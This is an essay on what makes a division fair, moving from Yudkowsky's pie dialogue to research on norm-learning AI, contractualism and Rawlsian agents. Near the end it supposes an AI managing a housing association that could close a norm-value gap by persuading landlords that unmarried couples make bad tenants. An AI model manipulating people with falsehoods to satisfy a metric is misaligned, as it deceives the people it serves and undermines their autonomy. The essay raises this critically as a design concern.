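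Xannon also favours thirds but wants a fair way to settle the dispute, and proposes averaging the three opinions. Zaire's share would then be

(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 14/36

and the others would get 11/36 each. Neither of the others accepts this. Zaire complains that there are only two theories of fairness here, and that Yancy's counts double just because Xannon shares it. Yancy answers that an equal split already takes Zaire's wishes into account, and that averaging rewards people for being selfish. If Zaire had claimed the whole pie, the average would have given Zaire 20/36, which is more than the half Zaire originally wanted. The others could protect themselves by claiming the whole pie too. That would bring everyone back to a third, but only because all three had misstated their views.

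A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested another compromise, dividing the pie in proportion to the claims of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. This gives Zaire 3/7, or about 43 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under averaging. The travellers would then need a fair way to choose between the two compromises. Yancy calls this passing the buck, since someone can always reject the next procedure as well.

The travellers agreed to divide the pie fairly, but they disagree about what "fair" means. If agreement makes a division fair, then no division of the pie is fair until somebody gives in, and it is unclear why giving in would make the division fair.

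### A division that nobody disputes

Yancy's best argument is that a split can be unfair even when everyone accepts it. Suppose the travellers were two men and a woman who had grown up in a society where everyone believes that men should get twice as much pie as women. Each man would take two fifths and the woman one fifth, and none of them would object.

Xannon asks where this unfairness could exist, if not in somebody's mind, and how a society can be unfair when nobody in it claims to have suffered an injury. Yancy replies with a society in which men sell women like farm animals and nobody has imagined an alternative. On Xannon's view, that society is fair until someone first thinks of a different arrangement, and then it becomes unfair, although the women's treatment has not changed.

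This is a serious problem for the view that actual agreement makes things fair. Xannon could say that silence is not agreement, or that agreement counts only if people know the alternatives. Either reply would mean giving up the original claim, because it requires judging the group's actual opinions by a better standard.

Yancy's own account is harder to defend. "Fairness is not agreement, fairness is symmetry," Yancy says, and takes this to mean equal shares. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that giving everyone the same amount of insulin would be a poor way to treat diabetics. Another asked what the travellers should do if one of them had been poisoned and the pie was the antidote.

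A rule can treat everyone symmetrically and still give them different amounts. "The hungriest person gets half" applies to all three travellers in the same way, provided that Zaire would accept a quarter on a day when Yancy was hungrier. Symmetry rules out "Zaire always gets half", but it allows both equal shares and shares based on hunger, so the travellers would still have to decide which differences between people matter.

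### Whether "fair" needs a judge

Whether a food is delicious depends on who is eating it, so two people who disagree about liver can both be right. If fairness also depends on the person judging, Yancy and Zaire are only reporting different tastes when they disagree about what is fair.

Yudkowsky rejects the view that social agreement settles what is fair. People who defend a position like his compare fairness with arithmetic. If a species found it unnatural to count 2 as prime, 2 would still be prime, and the species would be using a different concept. Likewise, they argue, once we define "fair" precisely, whether a division is fair doesn't depend on who judges it.

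Critics accept that any precise definition of fairness gives definite answers, but point out that Zaire can offer a precise definition too. Nothing in Yancy's definition gives Zaire a reason to act on it. Physicists choose between geometries by checking which one fits the space we live in, but there is no obvious equivalent check for definitions of fairness.

The comparison with arithmetic shows that a standard can give answers that no vote can change. A designer could program a machine to calculate those answers. But the designer would still have chosen the standard, and people who prefer another would want to know why this one applies to them.

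Xannon offers a way to narrow the choice. If a murderer attacks someone in an alley, a passer-by will side with the victim, because the victim's plea can persuade a stranger and the murderer's wish to kill cannot. Xannon concludes that morality consists of what can carry over from one person to another in this way. Yancy objects that the murder would be just as wrong if no one came past. Xannon's idea survives this objection if what matters is whether a stranger would be persuaded, even when none is there.

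### Preferences that institutions produce

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start by asking instead how people who disagree about values manage to live together. They answer that people share a sense of what is appropriate in each situation. Among strangers, this sense comes from norms that people uphold by approving and disapproving.

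Leibo and colleagues doubt that people share some hidden goal that an AI system could discover and pursue. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Leibo and colleagues object that his proposal treats deep moral disagreements as misunderstandings. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, even though people never come to want the same things.

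On this account, it may be appropriate to cut a cake down the middle, to let one person cut and the other choose, or to give less to someone on a diet. But the researchers do not infer that whatever is appropriate is fair. They mention slavery, which many people once considered appropriate, and research showing that women take on more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. Colleagues ask women to do these tasks more often than they ask men, and women agree more often. The theory therefore supports the claim that agreement reveals a group's standard, but not that it makes the standard fair.

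More radically, Leibo and colleagues often explain what people want by what they have done, whereas economists usually start with what people want and work out what they will do. Someone who grew up listening to folk music remembers enjoying it, concludes that they are the kind of person who likes folk music, and chooses it again. Similarly, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

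When the researchers presented these ideas online, one critic replied that values are free parameters, meaning that rationality limits how people pursue their goals but not which goals they have. One of the researchers answered that the theory rejects this view because conventions and institutions produce people's values, and that a model should be able to show how values change when institutions do. Other readers thought this left out biology. A hunter can watch a herd for years without adopting its social rules, they argued, so people must be disposed to learn from some examples and not from others. The theory allows for non-social influences but treats them as minor.

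If the theory is right, a machine cannot measure a person's taste for equality once and rely on it after the person moves to another community. But it might find that the person adjusts to new norms at a stable rate. Suppose someone thinks a fair offer is 50 per cent, moves to a place where the norm is 30, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year. Their standard falls to 46 per cent after one year and about 43 after two, but the rate stays the same. Leibo and colleagues know that adding a slow process of this kind can rescue the usual approach, but they compare such additions to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to keep a faulty model of the planets working. That seems too harsh in this case, because adding one number would give predictions that an observer could check.

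They also argue that no single scale of utility covers all of a person's commitments. Someone may belong to a religious group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that prizes smoky whiskies. The religious group has no view about which whisky is better, and the club does not care about abstinence. Without a context, the two commitments cannot be weighed against each other. A utility function that takes the context as an input could describe this person, so the argument counts only against a function that ignores context.

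Societies shape their members' preferences, which makes it harder to believe that agreement creates fairness. In the society where women get half as much pie, the women may sincerely prefer the smaller piece because they grew up with that rule. The rule would then have helped produce the contentment that is supposed to justify it. A machine that checked the rule against their preferences would find a perfect match, but that match would not show whether the rule was fair.

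### Rules that people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also think that people construct their preferences, but emphasise the reasons and values used to construct them. If a preference rests on reasons, others can ask whether those reasons are good. For example, someone who wants a larger share because they cared for a dying parent has given a reason that others can consider, unlike someone who just wants more.

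They conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's combined. Each system should follow standards that suit its role, and everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A tutoring program and an estate adviser would then follow different standards.

The difference is clearest when someone's interests conflict with a standard they accept. Rosa, whose mother left her the larger share of an estate, may want the adviser not to tell her brother about an old loan. But if she were asked how such advisers should behave in general, she may well say they should disclose all loans, since next time a loan could be hidden from her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that current methods of training AI on people's choices fail to distinguish these two kinds of judgement. Adding up preferences also gives people a reason to exaggerate, as Xannon's averaging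 did.

Contractualist theories base moral rules on what people could agree to. They can condemn the society in which men sell women, because women who understood the alternatives would have good reason to refuse. They also explain why a passer-by's sympathy matters, since the victim can offer a reason that others would accept.

Real negotiation is slow, and nobody can gather everyone affected before each decision. Sydney Levine and colleagues therefore propose resource-rational contractualism, in which people and machines use shortcuts that usually lead to roughly what a negotiation would have produced, and think more carefully about unusual or important cases. When friends split a restaurant bill, for example, equal shares are a good shortcut. If one of them had only soup, the others can imagine what they would all have agreed to before ordering. If a lot of money is involved, they should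 actually discuss it.

This could explain why people apply fairness rules quickly and still recognise exceptions. But a rule used as a shortcut for bargaining is only as good as the bargain it replaces. If the rule began as a deal among men, a machine that followed it would save effort but approximate the wrong bargain.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested grounding shared morality more broadly, in what many different beings would converge on. This would give outsiders some standing, and no single community's customs would settle the matter. But what the beings converged on would depend heavily on how they reason. In the discussion below his dialogue, Yudkowsky raised a difficulty for any appeal to ideal reasoning, which is that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. He asked whether an order would be the rational one if 98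 per cent of humans would choose it and call it uniquely correct, and if not, what procedure would decide. A reader, Paul Gowder, answered that if no procedure can be justified, the best anyone can do is rely on what their society accepts at the time.

That answer returns the argument to actual agreement. Contractualists can avoid this only by setting conditions for a fair negotiation in advance, such as that everyone knows the alternatives and nobody can threaten the others. These conditions are judgements about fairness, so their authority cannot come entirely from the agreement they make possible.

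### Disagreement about which bargain is fair

Even well-informed people who want to reach a fair agreement can disagree about the terms. Suppose that two players like those in Kagel and colleagues' experiment divide 100 chips, each worth three cents to the proposer and one cent to the responder, and that neither can pay the other afterwards. Three reasonable principles lead to very different divisions:

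| Principle | Chips for the responder | Proposer's money | Responder's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of chips | 50 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Equal amounts of money | 75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Largest total | 0 | $3.00 | $0 |

Each principle treats the players symmetrically, since swapping their names would not change the formula. A standard solution from bargaining theory, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, also gives each player 50 chips. The proposer therefore has a respectable argument for the division that pays them more.

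Suppose two AI agents negotiate for these players, each with a fixed rule. One accepts only equal numbers of chips, and the other accepts only equal amounts of money. They will fail to agree and both players will get nothing, although a deal under either rule would have left both better off. Both agents are strongly committed to fairness, yet two selfish agents might have reached a deal.

The agents would do better if each could recognise the other's principle as reasonable and they had a way to settle such conflicts. For instance, they could toss a coin to choose between the two divisions, which would give the proposer about $1.13 and the responder about $0.63 on average. But people also disagree about whether a coin toss is fair, as proposers and responders did in Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment. A procedure for settling conflicts can therefore make agreement more likely, but it doesn't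 remove every dispute about fairness.

Leibo and colleagues would see this as normal. They think each decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and they want societies to keep the losers engaged. They would rather have many AI systems that different communities adapt to their own standards. This works well for a comedy-writing assistant, since people who dislike its jokes can use another, but less well for the 100 chips, because the same division applies to both players.

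### People who had no say

The three travellers could all agree to equal shares, eat the pie, and still wrong the person who baked it. As one of Yudkowsky's readers argued, a freshly baked pie in a clearing probably belongs to someone, and that person has a better claim to it than any of the travellers.

Most agreements affect people who did not take part in them. A fishing village may share its catch in a way that every villager considers fair while leaving nothing for the village downstream. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that locally appropriate conduct can be harmful over a wider area. An AI system that learned the village's norms would be learning from the people who benefit from them.

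Contractualists reply that everyone affected must be able to accept the rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly want all relevant stakeholders to take part in the negotiation. But somebody has to decide who is relevant before it starts, and the people left out cannot use the negotiation to contest their exclusion. Future generations and animals cannot take part, so others must speak for them.

The voting rule also matters. If a simple majority is enough, 60 per cent of a population can agree to exploit the other 40. If everyone must consent, one person can block any change, and existing unfair arrangements will stay in place. Protecting the 40 per cent requires some limit on what a majority may decide, and that limit cannot depend on the same majority's approval.

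### Machines that change the norms they follow

A machine that follows a community's norms also influences them. Leibo and colleagues point out that if a chatbot says nothing when a user is abusive, the user may learn that people tolerate abuse. If the chatbot responds with abuse, the user may conclude that abuse is normal.

The effect could be large when machines take over much of the activity they learn from. Suppose people offer half of a sum on average, and a machine tries to match the average offer but, because of a small flaw, offers two percentage points less. At first it offers 48 per cent. If machines like it go on to make 80 per cent of all offers, the average falls to 48.4 per cent, and the machines then offer 46.4 per cent. Their offers keep falling until they settle at 40 per cent, so the two-point error grows to ten points even though people have not changed their offers. If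 people started to copy the machines, the norm would fall further.

A survey might then find that everyone considers 40 per cent normal. The agreement would be real, but it would be poor evidence of what people would have accepted without the machines, and it would be perverse to say that the flaw had made 40 per cent fair.

Learning only from human choices, or keeping a record of the norm from before the machines arrived, would stop this feedback, but it would also make the machines slow to respond when people had good reasons to change the norm. Alternatively, AI systems could point out inconsistencies in a community's rules and propose revisions, while people decide whether to adopt them. This gives the community more control, although a system that writes all the proposals can still steer the result.

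### A fixed principle above the learned norms

A designer might respond to all these difficulties by letting agents learn most norms but giving them one moral principle that does not depend on what others do. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built such agents, called RAWL·E. They worry that an agent that learns from existing behaviour will mistake what people do for what they ought to do.

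RAWL·E agents use maximin, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that requires making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible. After each action, an agent compares the lowest well-being in the group with what it was before. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if the lowest level has risen, and subtracts 0.4 if it could have raised that level but chose another action. Otherwise its reward stays the same.

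Four agents lived in a simulated world where they could gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being was how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carried. In one version, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. Ordinary agents could also see everyone's well-being and earned a reward for throwing berries, but they got no extra reward for helping the worst-off.

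The immediate rewards show how the principle works. An ordinary agent earns 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. RAWL·E agents have a lower base reward of 0.8 for eating, so that they do not simply receive more reward overall. If throwing a berry would help the worst-off agent, a RAWL·E agent earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it. If it eats the berry instead, it earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, assuming that this does not help the worst-off agent.

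The table gives average results for the allotments over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. An inequality score of 0 means perfect equality.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inequality of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
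| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent's well-being rose by about half, and the group as a whole was no worse off. Inequality in the number of berries eaten fell, but the other two differences in berries eaten could have been due to chance, and the gain in survival was tiny. The RAWL·E agents also developed more norms of sharing. For example, healthy agents with spare berries threw them to neighbours who were doing badly. Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents had adopted it.

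As expected, agents did more for the worst-off when they earned a reward for it. The experiment shows that a group can develop norms around a fixed principle without becoming poorer. It did not test whether the principle would overcome an unjust norm, because no RAWL·E agent joined a group that already had one. A harder test would put a single RAWL·E agent among agents that punished anyone who shared with a particular neighbour.

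A large enough reward can also outweigh the principle, just as it can outweigh a penalty for breaking a norm. If eating a berry were worth 1.4 instead of 0.8, the agent would earn 1.0 for eating it and only 0.9 for helping. The bonus is the same whether an action helps the worst-off a little or a lot. Woodgate and colleagues recognise that putting ethics into the reward requires measuring different goals on one scale, and they suggest adding explicit limits on unethical outcomes.

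This design brings back a fixed parameter, at a higher level than Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. The agents learn when to throw berries, but the designer sets how much the worst-off should matter, at 0.4.

Yancy and Zaire could both accept Rawls's maximin principle and still disagree about how to divide the pie, because they could disagree about what counts toward well-being. Suppose the pie contains six units of food, and that Xannon and Yancy have each eaten four units today while Zaire has eaten one. If well-being depends only on the pie, maximin gives each of them two units. If it depends on everything they have eaten today, maximin gives Zaire four units and the others one each, so that all three end up with five. Zaire would then get two thirds of the pie, after asking for only half.

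Someone must also choose the principle. Woodgate and colleagues hope that a principle from moral philosophy is less arbitrary than whatever a group happens to do, because philosophers have defended it with reasons. They admit that philosophers disagree and that principles can conflict. If the designer chooses, the people affected may ask who gave the designer that authority. If those people choose together, the principle rests on agreement again. Having a principle is still better than having none, because people can read maximin, criticise it and ask for another, whereas an agent that learns all its standards from its neighbours has no independent standard for judging theirs.

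### When norms and values drift apart

Sometimes a community's norms no longer match what its members value. This may have been true of the landlords who misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples, if their values had changed but their beliefs about the norm had not.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that a group of people and AI agents is in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. They propose a research programme for detecting when the norms no longer fit and restoring the fit, but have not yet tested it. The fit can break down because members have different priorities, because people discover what they value only when they have to act on it, or because a norm remains in force after it has stopped serving its purpose, as a vaccination requirement might after a pandemic has ended.

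Counting how many people comply would not show whether they support a norm, since some may obey only out of fear. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also watching for repeated violations, open challenges, falling trust and emotional reactions to enforcement. One violation may mean nothing, but a pattern suggests that the norm has lost support. They want separate measures for individuals, groups and whole systems, so that a satisfied majority does not hide an unhappy minority.

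An organisation can restore the fit between its norms and its members' values by revising the norms, or the members can reflect on their values and change them. Ajmeri and colleagues want to find the tipping points at which a change in values forces a change in norms, or a new norm permanently changes what people value. Norms have to adapt fast enough to stay relevant, but slowly enough that people can still predict one another.

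An AI system that tried only to close the gap between norms and values could do so in a troubling way. Suppose it managed a housing association and noticed that landlords were following a rule against renting to unmarried couples, which they privately disliked. It could publish their real opinions, after which the rule would probably collapse, or it could persuade them that unmarried couples make bad tenants. Both methods would score equally on a measure of the gap. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent and to respect people's autonomy, which would count against the second method. They also say that some disobedience can be healthy, and that a group can function well without a perfect fit between its norms and values.

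The society that gives women half as much pie would score very well on such a measure, because its norm matches its members' values and nobody breaks it or complains. If one woman began to object, the measure would record a new problem. A system designed to avoid conflict would then have a reason to change her mind, unless its designers had given it a standard by which she could be right and everyone else wrong.
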